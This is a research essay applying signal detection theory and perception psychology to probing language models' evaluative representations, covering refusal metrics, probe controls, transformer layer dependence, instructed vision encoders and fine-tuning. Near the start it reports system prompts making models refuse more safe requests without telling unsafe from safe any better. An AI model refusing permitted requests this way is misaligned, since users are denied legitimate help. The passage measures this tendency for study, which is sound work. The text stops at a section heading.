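Signal detection theory separates an observer's ability to tell two cases apart from its readiness to say yes. The observer collects evidence and says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the theory to refusals. Unsafe requests are the signal and a refusal counts as a yes, so refusing an unsafe request is a hit and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. With H as the hit rate and FA as the false-alarm rate,

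d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the sensitivity d′ as the distance between the average evidence produced by each of the two kinds of request, in units of the evidence's spread. The criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages, and the model refuses readily when c is low.

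Suppose a model refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. An instruction to be careful raises the rates to 93% and 31%. This leaves d′ at about 2 but lowers c to about −0.5, so the model refuses more readily without getting any better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* found that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, mostly have this effect.

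A change in c can't always be attributed to the decision, or a change in d′ to perception. Xie and Zhang, in a commentary on Firestone and Scholl's article, explain the problem with c. If happy thoughts made every patch of grey look slightly brighter, people would say "bright" more often but would be no better at telling a bright patch from a dim one. Only c would change, even though their perception had changed. In Xie and Zhang's own experiment, c changed and d′ did not, so they had to use participants' pupil responses to argue that the patches looked different. Likewise, a steering vector that added the same amount of apparent danger to every message would alter the model's representation of each one but leave d′ unchanged.

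The second inference can fail too, since the d′ of a model's answers measures only the evidence that the answers use. In Laubrock's study, post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, although probes could still separate the texts. A d′ below zero means that the model treats the evidence as pointing in the wrong direction, which a shift of the threshold cannot cause.

Both formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for signals and non-signals. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this with three language models on 168,000 trials of factual questions. If the spreads are equal, a plot of z(H) against z(FA) at different thresholds is a line with a slope of 1. Cacioli measured slopes between 0.52 and 0.84. On a line with slope s and intercept a,

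d′ = a + (s − 1) z(FA)

so the computed sensitivity depends on the threshold. With a slope of 0.6, lowering the threshold enough to raise z(FA) by 1 reduces d′ by 0.4, even though the underlying evidence is unchanged. Small changes in d′ therefore mean little unless researchers have measured the model at several thresholds.

### Simple differences between stimuli

Levin and Banaji (2006) reported that a Black face looks darker than a White face even when the two pictures have the same average brightness. Many researchers regarded this as one of the best examples of knowledge affecting perception, partly because readers could see the difference for themselves. Firestone and Scholl blurred the pictures until most viewers thought the faces were of the same race. Those viewers still judged the blurred version of the Black face to be darker. The pattern of light and shadow in the pictures can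 therefore produce the effect even when viewers see no difference in race.

Levin and colleagues replied that people who had to label one blurred face "Black" and the other "White" still did better than chance. Firestone and Scholl then asked 100 people to label a black square and a white square by race, and all 100 labeled the black square "African-American". People with only two options can choose the expected one without perceiving the property in question. A probe with two labels can likewise succeed by using anything that differs between the two sets of examples.

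In text, the most likely difference is vocabulary. Messages that researchers label dangerous contain words like "overdose" and "weapon" more often than harmless ones do, and a probe can learn the words. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of classifier on the text alone, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes. Each prompt becomes a list of numbers that record how often each word in the vocabulary occurs in it. Words found in most prompts get less weight. The classifier learns from these lists as a probe learns from activations. The best text-only classifier in that study used sequences of three to five characters instead of words, so it is worth trying more than one kind.

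How much a probe can achieve from vocabulary alone depends on the property. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) scores classifiers by the probability that they rank a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers using only word counts scored 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic language and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. For sentiment they scored 0.83, while a probe scored 0.97, because the meaning of phrases such as "not bad" depends on how the words combine. A toxicity probe that scores 0.95 at an early layer may therefore be detecting only vocabulary.

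A harder test uses examples whose wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trains probes to identify which capabilities a query requires. On ordinary queries, a probe on the Llama 3.1 8B model was right 94% of the time and a word-count classifier 83%. On 220 queries with deceptive wording, the probe fell to 60% and the classifier to 39%. The probe evidently used more than vocabulary. Its large drop suggests it used vocabulary as well, though the deceptive queries may also have been harder.

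Probes can also memorise labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a control task in which each word receives a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. In a control for valence, "corpse" might be labelled good and "table" bad. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and remembering its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task was very little evidence about what ELMo represents.

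Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer. A probe for valence could likewise do well in an early layer by memorising which words its training examples labelled as good, even if evaluation begins later.

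Control tasks have problems of their own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that a control task is quite unlike a natural language task because its ideal solution is a simple lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the network has random weights, so this accuracy depends on the representations as well as the probe. Selectivity therefore does not measure only the probe's capacity to memorise, but it still gives a useful warning when a layer that does well on valence does nearly as well on random labels.

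Even a probe that passes these tests may rely on something other than the property it is named for. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that the features most closely related to a sentiment probe's score were mainly in the network's first eleven layers. The most informative of these features, which appeared in 87 of 100 cases, responded almost identically to positive and negative texts. It seems to have detected the type of text, such as a review, rather than whether the writer liked anything, so finding such features in early layers may not mean that the network evaluates early.

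### Attention and rerouted information

Witt and colleagues (2008) reported that golfers who putt well judge the hole to be larger. The effect disappeared when Cañal-Bruland and colleagues (2011) drew attention away from the hole as players putted, either by hiding the hole or by making them putt around a windmill's moving blades. Attended objects can look larger, so successful players may just have been paying more attention to the hole. Firestone and Scholl compare such shifts of attention to moving one's eyes, which changes only the input to perception. They admit that there is less experimental evidence for this pitfall than for the others.

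Beck and Clevenger, who study vision in the brain, write that attention is nothing like turning off the lights. When people search films for either humans or vehicles, neurons throughout the visual cortex, including its first area, become tuned to that category. Firestone and Scholl reply that attention to a feature is like looking through tinted glass, and that attention is part of perception anyway. This reply protects their thesis but narrows it, because a goal could then have a large effect on early vision without counting as a counterexample.

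In a transformer, a change in how attention routes information can look like a change in the features themselves. For example, a model might read the message about 8000 mg of Tylenol after one of two instructions. With the first instruction, the last position draws mostly on the dose. With the second, it draws mostly on the user's remark that they feel great. A danger probe at the last position will give different scores, although the network may represent the dose and its danger identically in both runs. To check, a researcher can apply the probe at the words that state the dose and the drug. They can also fix the routing by copying the attention weights from one run into the other, and if the difference in scores then disappears, it depended on routing.

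But a difference in routing can matter. A transformer also uses attention to combine "8000 mg" with "Tylenol". If a preference changed that step in an early layer, it would interfere with how the network works out what the message says, and the comparison with eye movements would no longer fit.

### Moral words and fashion words

Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) showed people strings of letters for 40 to 60 milliseconds and asked whether each was a word. People did better with moral words, such as "illegal", than with words such as "limited". The researchers concluded that moral concerns shape what we become aware of, which would be a clear case of values affecting perception.

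But the moral words were also related to each other. They included "law", "justice", "crime" and "guilty", while the other list had words like "steel", "tired" and "house". People recognise "nurse" more easily after reading "doctor", because the first word activates the second in memory before it appears. This effect, called semantic priming, can happen without any change in vision. When Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with moral words, the advantage was 3.9%. It was 8.6% with words about clothing, such as "pajamas", and 4.3% with words about transport.

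Gantman and Van Bavel replied that Firestone and Scholl had not assigned people at random to the three experiments. They also doubted that moral words prime each other, since words like "kill" and "just" have little in common. Firestone and Scholl answered that random assignment would matter if they were claiming a difference between the categories, but they were claiming there was none. As for priming, a moral word on one trial improved recognition of a moral word on the next by 5% more than it improved recognition of other words. The corresponding figures for transport and fashion words were 6% and 9%. A small moral effect could still exist alongside priming, but the advantage for moral words is not evidence of one, because fashion words have the advantage too.

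The same control would be useful in a network. If moral words were unusually easy to decode from early layers, researchers would need to test fashion words that are as common and as closely related to one another. Memory can also mislead when a model recognises a familiar example and gives its usual answer. In the Kanizsa figure, three discs with wedges cut out of them create the impression of a triangle that isn't there. Watanabe turned the discs so that the wedges faced outwards, which removes the triangle for people, but the models still reported a triangle in 90 to 100% of cases. In a preliminary check, summaries of the models' reasoning included the name of the illusion and its typical answer before the models responded. Recognition doesn't explain every result, because the larger model's answers reversed when Watanabe reversed the arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer figure.

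A study of moral perception could use the same two controls. It could remove what makes a familiar case harmful while keeping its recognisable form, or reverse who harms whom while keeping the words. If the activations that supposedly represent harm stay the same, they probably represent the familiar case.

### Do the pitfalls define perception too narrowly?

Firestone and Scholl's article appeared with 34 commentaries, and many critics accepted some of the pitfalls but not the conclusion. Gantman and Van Bavel objected mainly to the definition, writing that a notion of perception without attention, inference or expectation "whittles the fascinating and broad domain of perception to sawdust". Vinson, Abney and colleagues, in *Perception, As You Make It*, add that every experiment requires participants to understand and remember instructions and to pay attention, so no task can isolate perception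 in this narrow sense.

Firestone and Scholl reply that their notion of perception includes seeing that one thing caused another, that something is alive, and even that something is beautiful, provided that experiments find a mark of visual processing. For example, when people repeatedly watch one ball launch another, their impression of causation weakens only at the part of the retina where the launches appeared, as happens with certain colour afterimages. This is a good answer to the charge that they reduce perception to colours and edges, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, who were asking which influences on perception should count. Listing what we can perceive doesn't explain why an influence that works through attention or memory should be excluded.

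The critics also return to the brain's descending pathways. Vinson and colleagues point out that the first visual area receives some signals from hearing and from the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Firestone and Scholl reply that theories built on such feedback can accommodate any result, since they do not predict when knowledge will fail to affect vision, as it does in illusions. They also cite Moshe Gur's argument that the feedback is too coarse to change fine details, because it passes through areas whose neurons each respond to a region of the visual field at least as wide as a palm at arm's length. Finally, they compare the mind to a computer that runs Microsoft Word and Tetris on the same processor without the two programs sharing information.

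The computer comparison is a convincing reply to arguments from wiring alone. It is less convincing against recordings like those from Li's monkeys, which concern what the system computes. Gur's argument allows for coarser effects. The neural evidence is especially hard to dismiss for networks, because internal recordings are the best evidence available and researchers would otherwise have only the model's answers.

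Some critics offered effects that they believe avoid all six pitfalls. Witzel and colleagues asked people to adjust a picture of a banana until it looked grey. People made it slightly blue, as if a grey banana still looked a little yellow to them. They did not do this with objects that have no typical colour, such as a striped sock. Firestone and Scholl were impressed, but suggest that people may overcorrect because they know that bananas are yellow, or that the effect comes from long experience of bananas. This unresolved dispute is about whether knowledge affects perception, rather than whether values do.

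*Perception and Cognition Are Largely Independent, but Still Affect Each Other* (2017) accepts the pitfalls but argues that a sharp boundary between perception and cognition is implausible. It holds that early perception has to be stable, since people could hardly walk out of a room if perceived distances changed with their desires, but that concepts and motives can affect later perception. A network could be organised in the same way, but this argument gives no reason to expect it, because a language model does not have to move through physical space.

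### Where the comparison with networks fails

Networks are in some respects much easier to study than people. Laubrock describes a network as a program "whose every state can be recorded, replaced, and restored". An experimenter can run the same prompt a thousand times, change one vector at one position, and be sure that nothing carries over from the previous trial. Psychologists have to infer what a person sees from what the person says or does.

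But researchers who study networks also lack an agreed percept, which both sides in psychology take for granted. Everyone agrees that the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure look unequal, and the dispute is about what can influence how things look. Firestone and Scholl even invite readers to put a $20 bill beside a $1 bill and check whether the more valuable one looks closer. Nobody can look at a message through a network's early layers. Researchers have only activations, from which different probes extract different things, and if they try enough layers, positions and probes, they will eventually find a probe reading that an intervention has changed.

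### A checklist for studies of networks

1. Name the layer, positions and descriptive property that stand for perception before looking at the results.
2. Include a case in which the effect should vanish, and make sure the intervention does not directly shift the probe or scale that measures it.
3. Measure the representation of the input separately from the answer.
4. Try the same wording on inputs that lack the property, and report both d′ and c.
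5. Compare probes with classifiers that see only the text, and with random labels. For pictures, match colour, texture and shape.
6. Check whether the effect remains when attention weights are fixed, and whether it appears at the words or image regions concerned.
7. Repeat the test with a related category that has no evaluative importance, and with familiar cases altered so that the usual answer is wrong.

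## Can a network's later stages influence its earlier ones?

A preference can change how a network represents its input only if it reaches the layers that form that representation. In the brain, nerve pathways run from higher areas down to lower ones, and psychologists disagree about what these pathways carry. A standard transformer has no such pathways, so its design determines exactly which activations can affect which others.

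### What each activation depends on

Most chatbots run on decoder-only transformers, which process and write text from left to right. Write h(l, t) for the residual stream at token position t after layer l. The layer computes this vector from the streams that left the layer below, at position t and at earlier positions:

h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + blockₗ( h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, t) )

The right-hand side contains nothing from layer l or above. Each vector on the right is likewise computed only from layers below its own, down to the token embeddings. Layer 5 therefore depends only on the embeddings and on layers 1 to 4, and no edit at layer 20, whatever its strength or position in the text, can change layer 5 if the text stays the same.

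A three-layer network reading a two-token text is enough to show this. Suppose each token's stream is a single number that starts at 1, and each layer adds to it the sum of the current numbers for that token and any earlier ones. After layer 1, the first token has 1 + 1 = 2 and the second has 1 + (1 + 1) = 3. Now suppose a researcher adds 10 to the first token's number after layer 2.

| | First token | Second token | First token, with edit | Second token, with edit |
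|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Layer 3 | 8 | 20 | 28 | 30 |

The edit changes both tokens at layer 3 but nothing else in its own layer or below. The second token comes later in the text, but its layer-2 value is still 8, because layer 2 computes it from layer 1. Real blocks are far more complicated, but the argument depends only on their inputs. It also applies to ordinary convolutional networks and to vision transformers, where each position can use information from every other position, but only from lower layers.

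If a network's own preferences first form at layer 20, they cannot influence its first 19 layers while it processes a given text. Early layers could still compute evaluative content independently, so this does not establish that values are confined to late decision stages. Preferences could also influence any perception that occurs after they form. A preference that forms at layer 10 can affect layers 11 and above, some of which may still be identifying what the text describes.

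### Instructions before and after the content

Suppose a system prompt reads "You hate recommending drugs" and the message about 8000 mg of Tylenol follows. When the network processes the word "Tylenol", attention can draw on the instruction from the first layer onwards, so early layers may represent the word differently than they would without the instruction. This could be a preference penetrating perception or only a context effect.

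The dependence argument helps to tell these apart. At layer 1, "Tylenol" can draw only on the embeddings of "hate", "drugs" and the other words, which are the same in any sentence. At layer 5, it can draw on the instruction after four layers of processing. If the network needs 15 layers to turn the instruction into a preference that would guide its choices, that preference can first affect "Tylenol" at layer 16. Any effect on "Tylenol" before layer 16 must come from something less than that preference, such as the presence of "drugs" nearby, and is a context effect.

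Goals reach animals through their senses too. The macaques in Li's experiment used the colour of the bars in front of them to tell which task to do, and the results still seem to show an effect of the task. The colour presumably mattered only because the monkeys had learned what it meant, and a different colour could have signalled the same task. A researcher could look for something similar in a network by writing several instructions that produce the same preference in different words. They could also copy the layer-15 activations from the instruction into a run with a neutral instruction of the same length. If the network's representation of "Tylenol" then changed from layer 16 upwards as the preference predicts, whatever the original wording, the preference would be a good explanation of the change.

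If the instruction comes after the message, it can't change the activations at the message's own words at any layer, because no position can draw on later ones. Any difference in the reply then arises at the instruction or after it. Putting the instruction last is therefore a simple way to vary a goal while holding those activations fixed. But later positions can draw on the dose again and reassess its danger, so a probe at the last token may still give a different reading when the instruction changes.

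### The model's own text as a way back

When a language model chooses a token, the token's embedding enters the first layer at the next position. In ordinary use, this is the only route from the last layer back to the first, and it carries little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one choice carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the residual stream at a single position typically contains thousands of numbers. Attention makes the rest of what the late layers computed available to later positions, but only in layers above the one that produced it.

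The new token also does not change the activations for earlier text. If the model writes "That is an overdose", the vectors at "8000 mg" stay the same, but the sentence can affect how the model processes later text. If the user answers "I feel fine", the early layers at "fine" can draw on the word "overdose". Late layers therefore have many more chances to influence early ones when a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. The influence is still indirect, because it works by changing the input.

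### Vision encoders that never see the question

Most vision–language models separate perception from the user's request more strictly. According to *iGVLM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), their vision encoder processes the picture without access to the instruction, so the language model receives the same visual features whatever the user asks. Such an encoder is encapsulated in Fodor's sense, because it can use only the picture and what training has stored in its weights. If a user uploads a photograph of a mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat, the question cannot make the encoder extract more detail from the gills, and the language model cannot recover detail that the encoder has dropped.

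Engineers regard this as a defect and have built encoders that do receive the question. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (Mao, Lin and Chu, 2026) describes LIVE, a system from Google in which a text encoder turns the question into a vector that enters the vision transformer together with the image. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write questions and answers about photographs, producing about 16.4 million combinations of image, question and answer. They then trained the vision encoder to produce outputs close to the text embedding of the right answer. On MMVP, a test built from pairs of similar-looking images that differ in some detail, LIVE scored 76.3%, while the encoder it was based on, which does not receive the question, scored 37.0%.

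An instruction can thus make visual processing much more useful, though some of the gain may come from the extra training data. Because training pushed LIVE's output towards the correct answer, the end of this encoder is as much a decision stage as a perceptual one, and its output should change with the question. To show that the question alters perception, researchers would need to examine the encoder's earlier layers and measure properties of the picture that the question does not mention.

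The design of Liu and colleagues keeps the two influences more distinct. It runs two versions of the same encoder side by side. One is frozen and never receives the instruction. In the other, the instruction adjusts the features in every block, which one can write as

adjusted feature = γ(c) × normalised feature + β(c)

where c is a vector that summarises the instruction. The factor γ amplifies or weakens a feature that the picture already produces, while β can add some of the feature even where the picture contains none. The system then adds the adjusted output to the frozen output. On MMStar, a test of detailed reasoning about images, it scored 4.4 points higher on average than a comparable system with an ordinary encoder. An earlier design called QA-ViT, which feeds text only into the encoder's upper layers, gained 1.2 points. With a larger language model, the gains were 3.6 and 3.1 points,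 so it is not clear that reaching the earliest blocks makes much difference.

In both systems, the signal that reaches the early layers is a question from the user rather than one of the network's own preferences. These systems show that outside information can change early visual processing if the designers provide a connection. In the usual design, which has no such connection, the prompt cannot change what the encoder extracts from a picture.

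### What telling a model the truth does to illusions

Watanabe found that models still gave illusory answers after the prompt had stated the truth. His full experiment shows how far those answers depended on the drawings. In October 2026 he gave the drawings to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 with eight kinds of prompt, which he calls an instruction ladder. The first contained a false statement about the drawing, and the next asked a neutral question such as "Which line looks longer?" Another warned the model not to be fooled by appearances, and another asked which line is actually longer. The remaining four told it that the drawing was an illusion, then what kind, then its name, and finally the true answer. He used three wordings of each prompt and sixteen repetitions, with extended reasoning on or off, and collected 460,800 answers.

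Each illusion came in a normal version, a version with the misleading elements reversed, and a control without them. Where the question had two possible sides, such as top and bottom, Watanabe took the answers that named a side and calculated the share that named the side the illusion favours:

D = n(illusion side) / [n(illusion side) + n(other side)]

Reversing the drawing moves the illusion to the other side, so a model that always answers "top" scores 0.5. Sonnet with reasoning scored 0.81 on the neutral question and 0.85 after the prompt had given the true answer. Haiku without reasoning scored 0.54 and 0.55, so its choice of side hardly depended on the drawing.

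Among the prompts that asked how a drawing looked, only the warning made illusory answers less common. Information about the illusion did not reduce them. On the illusions, between 81% and 87% of the answers that named a side contradicted the false statement. Sonnet usually agreed with such statements on the control drawings, so the illusion evidently affected its answers more than the statement did.

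For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pattern seems to move, Watanabe subtracted the rate of illusory answers on the control drawings. The effects were smaller and less certain. After the prompt had given the truth, the misleading elements influenced Sonnet's answers for 16 of the 25 illusions with reasoning and 13 without, counting both types of question. For Haiku, the figures were 14 and 6. The illusion in which a vertical line looks longer than an equal horizontal one had no such effect in any setting.

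These results resemble the persistence of illusions in people. An encoder that does not receive the prompt would help explain them, since its output would be the same before and after the model learned the truth. But the models gave the illusory answer much less often when asked about physical length, and on control drawings with a real difference of 10%, Sonnet and the reasoning version of Haiku picked the larger side at least 99% of the time. The visual information was apparently good enough for a correct answer, and the question determined which answer the model gave. Watanabe recorded only answers, so the study cannot show whether the illusory ones come from the encoder or from learned descriptions of such figures.

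With extended reasoning, a model's own text can affect its answer. When reasoning was on, Haiku's D after the true statement rose from 0.55 to 0.77, so its answers followed the drawings more closely. But Watanabe also set the models to a higher level of effort when reasoning was on, which could explain the change instead. Even if the reasoning caused it, the way the model represented the lines may not have changed.

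### Networks with feedback built in

*Low-Dimensional Frontal Feedback Resolves High-Dimensional Visual Ambiguity in Human Visual Cortex* describes long-range feedback as a major difference between brains and artificial networks. In its experiments, when so much of a face was hidden that the visual evidence became insufficient, part of the prefrontal cortex maintained a simple belief about whether the object was animate and sent it back to a visual area. This result goes beyond showing that descending pathways exist, because it identifies what information the feedback carries. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks* adds that such signals seem to change the strength of activity in the cortex without starting it, which is roughly what the factor γ does in an instructed encoder.

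*Visual Emotion Perception in a Deep Neural Network Model* introduces EmoFB, a model that applies the idea to emotion. EmoFB connects a hierarchy of visual layers to an affective system that appraises a picture's emotional content. One feedback signal carries this appraisal back to the visual layers. Another, called external steering, carries expectations from outside the model, such as which category of emotion to look for. The researchers tested the model on single pictures, pictures side by side, and overlaid pictures, which are the hardest to tell apart.

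External steering had the larger effect. It improved recognition in difficult conditions and made pictures of the same emotional category cluster more tightly in the model's feature space. Feedback also made the model's representations more similar to fMRI recordings of human brain activity in the early visual cortex, higher visual areas and the amygdala.

EmoFB shows that affective signals can reshape visual features when someone builds the connection, but not that networks develop this influence on their own. Its stronger signal is also more like an instruction about what to look for than a desire. The tighter clusters are ambiguous too, because the feedback may already contain the category "fear". Adding it to the features of frightening pictures would then pull them together even if the model extracted nothing more from the pictures, just as adding a danger vector raises the score of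 a danger probe. Steering towards the wrong category would help test this. If a peaceful picture moved into the "fear" cluster while the model's representation of its shapes and objects stayed the same, the feedback would mainly have added a label.

### Training as the slow route

Ordinary networks do have a route from late layers to early ones, but it works during training. The smallest possible case has one early weight w₁ and one late weight w₂, so that an input x produces the output y = w₂w₁x. If the error is ½(y − target)², the gradient that training uses to adjust the early weight is

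(y − target) · w₂ · x

The update to the early weight depends on the late weight w₂. If w₂ is zero, the early weight does not change, and if w₂ changes sign, the same error pushes the early weight the other way. In a deep network, the combined effect of all the later layers takes the place of w₂. What late layers do with a feature therefore influences the layers that produce it, but this happens through training, not while the network processes an input.

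In *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Leem, Keil and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate Pavlovian conditioning, in which a neutral stimulus gains emotional meaning by being paired with something pleasant or unpleasant. Their model starts with VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects. VGG-16 feeds into a valence module, which has two fully connected layers and an output unit that rates the picture from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant). A shortcut also connects VGG-16's early layers directly to this module. The researchers first trained the model to predict human ratings of emotional pictures, and its predictions correlated moderately with those ratings, at about 0.4.

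To condition the model, the researchers showed it images with a striped patch in one corner and an emotional photograph in the opposite corner. Stripes at 45° always appeared with one of 22 very unpleasant photographs, and stripes at 135° with one of 22 very pleasant ones. The model had to predict the photograph's rating. Before conditioning, it rated both patches alone as close to neutral, at 5.37 and 5.48. Afterwards it rated them 2.31 and 8.01. The effect spread to stripes at similar angles and, more weakly, to patches in other corners. The model formed no association when the researchers paired the patches with random ratings instead.

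The researchers had frozen all of VGG-16, so the early visual layers could not change. Only the shortcut and the valence module could learn, and most of the measured convergence was at the end. In the last layer before the output, the correlation between the activity a patch produced and the activity its photographs produced rose by 0.33 for the unpleasant pair and 0.18 for the pleasant one. It rose by 0.15 and 0.08 in the layer before that, and stayed about the same in the shortcut's layers. This concentration is partly a result of the design, so it does not show that emotional learning would leave early layers alone if they were free to change. Leem and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite research in which the human sensory cortex takes part in emotional learning.

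They also report that the new emotional code effectively overwrote the orientation of the stripes. A classifier trained on activations from before conditioning distinguished 45° from 135° perfectly, but fell to chance on activations from after conditioning in all four trainable layers. However, the conditioned model rated the two patches more than five points apart, so information about their orientation must have reached its output. The network probably now encoded orientation in a different form, which the old classifier could not decode. A classifier trained on the new activations would have shown whether it did.

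### Which layers fine-tuning changes

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on examples of good responses, and preference training uses rewards or comparisons between better and worse responses. If this training changed only the last layers, any values it taught would probably be there.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the late layers most. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied Mistral-7B and the OLMo2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the 13-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning changed the attention weights by about 0.05 in the early layers and by more than 0.10 in the last. They also compared the largest model's representations before and after fine-tuning, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the relations among examples are the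 same. The score stayed above 0.98 until layer 56, then fell to about 0.94. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports a comparable pattern in a 120-billion-parameter model, where more than half of the weight change was in the last third of the network.

The layers that change most during training need not be the ones that most affect performance. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), the weight change about 60% of the way through the network was a good predictor of how much a model's accuracy improved. Zhao and colleagues also trained one part of the network at a time. On a test involving toxic language, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 45.0% when they trained only the first tenth of its layers, 47.7% with the fifth tenth and 38.2% with the last. Training only the last layers worked worst, even though they change most when all layers are trained.

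Zhao and colleagues left out preference training, which is more relevant to values. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after several kinds of reinforcement learning, including training on human preferences and training for mathematics and reasoning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed practically the same. In the two cases they broke down by layer, one of which used training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, nearly all layers, including the early ones, had a similar proportion of changed weights. This is good evidence that preference training changes early layers, but a count of changed weights does not measure how much each change affects the model's behaviour.

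Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, tried to measure that effect by copying activations from a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the original model, one layer at a time. On 80 pairs of responses that people had compared, copying the middle layers did the most to make the original model favour the preferred one, while early and late layers had little effect. However, Chaudhury describes the fine-tuned model as a product of supervised fine-tuning, so the study does not isolate preference training. A regression also singled out layer 8, but with a negative coefficient, so larger differences between the two models at that layer went with smaller gains. Finally, changes to early layers may help only when combined with the fine-tuned layers above them, which the original model lacks.

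*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports contrary evidence. In its experiments, preference training brought substantial improvements when restricted to the bottom layers, but only limited ones when restricted to the top layers. A change near the input can affect every later layer, so early layers may be an effective place to make a correction even if unrestricted training would have made it elsewhere.

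Preference training can therefore change a model's behaviour through its early layers, and it does alter their weights. None of these studies shows that it increases the evaluative content of those layers. To show this, researchers would have to compare that content in the same early layers before and after training, using inputs matched for vocabulary. They would also need to know whether training created new directions for refusal or preference, or only changed how the model uses existing ones.

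### Agents that share an encoder

Many reinforcement-learning agents combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common design in which both share the layers that process what the agent observes and split only at the end. The critic's output cannot change the shared layers while they process a given observation, but during training, errors from both parts are used to adjust these layers. Learning to predict reward therefore shapes the agent's perception from the first layer onwards. If the critic's errors dominate, the shared layers may become good for predicting reward but poor for choosing actions.

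*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the conflict with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent only has to tell whether to accept or reject the current part to act well, but it needs the number of parts left to predict its reward. A representation ideal for prediction can treat two situations as the same because they lead to the same reward, even though the agent should accept the part in one and reject it in the other. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) gives a related reason for keeping the actor and critic networks separate. Predicting reward requires fine details of the particular task, and an actor that shares a representation of those details tends to generalise poorly to new tasks.

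Garcin and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with many different levels. Some agents had one shared encoder, and others had separate encoders for the actor and the critic. The researchers then estimated how much information each encoder's output contained. With a standard training method called PPO, the critic's encoder contained 35% more information than the shared one about which level the agent was playing, and the actor's contained 20% less. The actor's encoder contained 23% more information than the shared one about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's contained 48% less. Predicting reward had evidently affected what the shared encoder extracted from the screen. Separate encoders also performed better than a shared one in a model with four times as many parameters.

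Unexpectedly, the actor's separate encoder contained 37% more information about future reward than the shared encoder had, although the critic's errors no longer trained it. The critic still influenced the encoder indirectly, because its estimates determined which actions training reinforced. Garcin and colleagues found that this influence had led the agent into situations where the screen contained more information about future reward. The share of this information that the actor's encoder extracted had not changed significantly, so the increase came mainly from there being more to extract.

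## How early can evaluative content be read from a language model?

Training can put evaluative content into any layer of a language model, so researchers use probes to find out which layers have it. Their results differ on how early it appears. In some models the first layer already separates moral from neutral sentences, while in others a measure of valence detects almost nothing until past the middle layer. The results differ partly because the studies tested different distinctions. Recognising the word "betrayed" takes much less processing than working out whether a particular lie was kind. Of the checks listed above, those on vocabulary, position and related categories matter most for these studies.

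### How a layer-wise probe works

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, describes a typical method. It starts with pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The researcher runs each sentence through a language model and averages the residual stream over all the tokens at every layer, which gives one vector per sentence per layer. The researcher then trains a separate linear probe for each layer on most of the pairs and tests it on the rest. The onset is the first layer where the probe's accuracy passes a threshold, here 60%.

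A toy network shows that a probe can be accurate without detecting evaluative content. Suppose each word's vector has a 1 in its own slot and zeros elsewhere. Averaged over its four words, "She betrayed the woman" has ¼ in the "betrayed" slot, and the neutral sentence has ¼ in the "greeted" slot. A probe with a weight of 4 on the "betrayed" slot and −4 on the "greeted" slot gives them scores of 1 and −1. It also classifies "They betrayed the king" and "They greeted the king" perfectly, although the network contains nothing about betrayal except that it is a different word from greeting. If later blocks don't change these slots, the probe's accuracy stays at 100% from the first layer to the last.

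On "She cheated the woman", however, the score is 0, so the probe does no better than chance. For the probe to classify this sentence reliably, the network has to give "cheated" a vector similar to that of "betrayed". Trained networks often do this for words that occur in similar contexts, so a real probe can succeed on words that weren't in its training data. This requires the network to have learned which words are used similarly, but not to combine the words in a sentence.

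Averaging across positions also makes it easier for a probe to succeed at early layers, because the average includes the position of the loaded word. The probe can use that word before attention has moved information about it to the end of the sentence.

### Six moral foundations in the first layer

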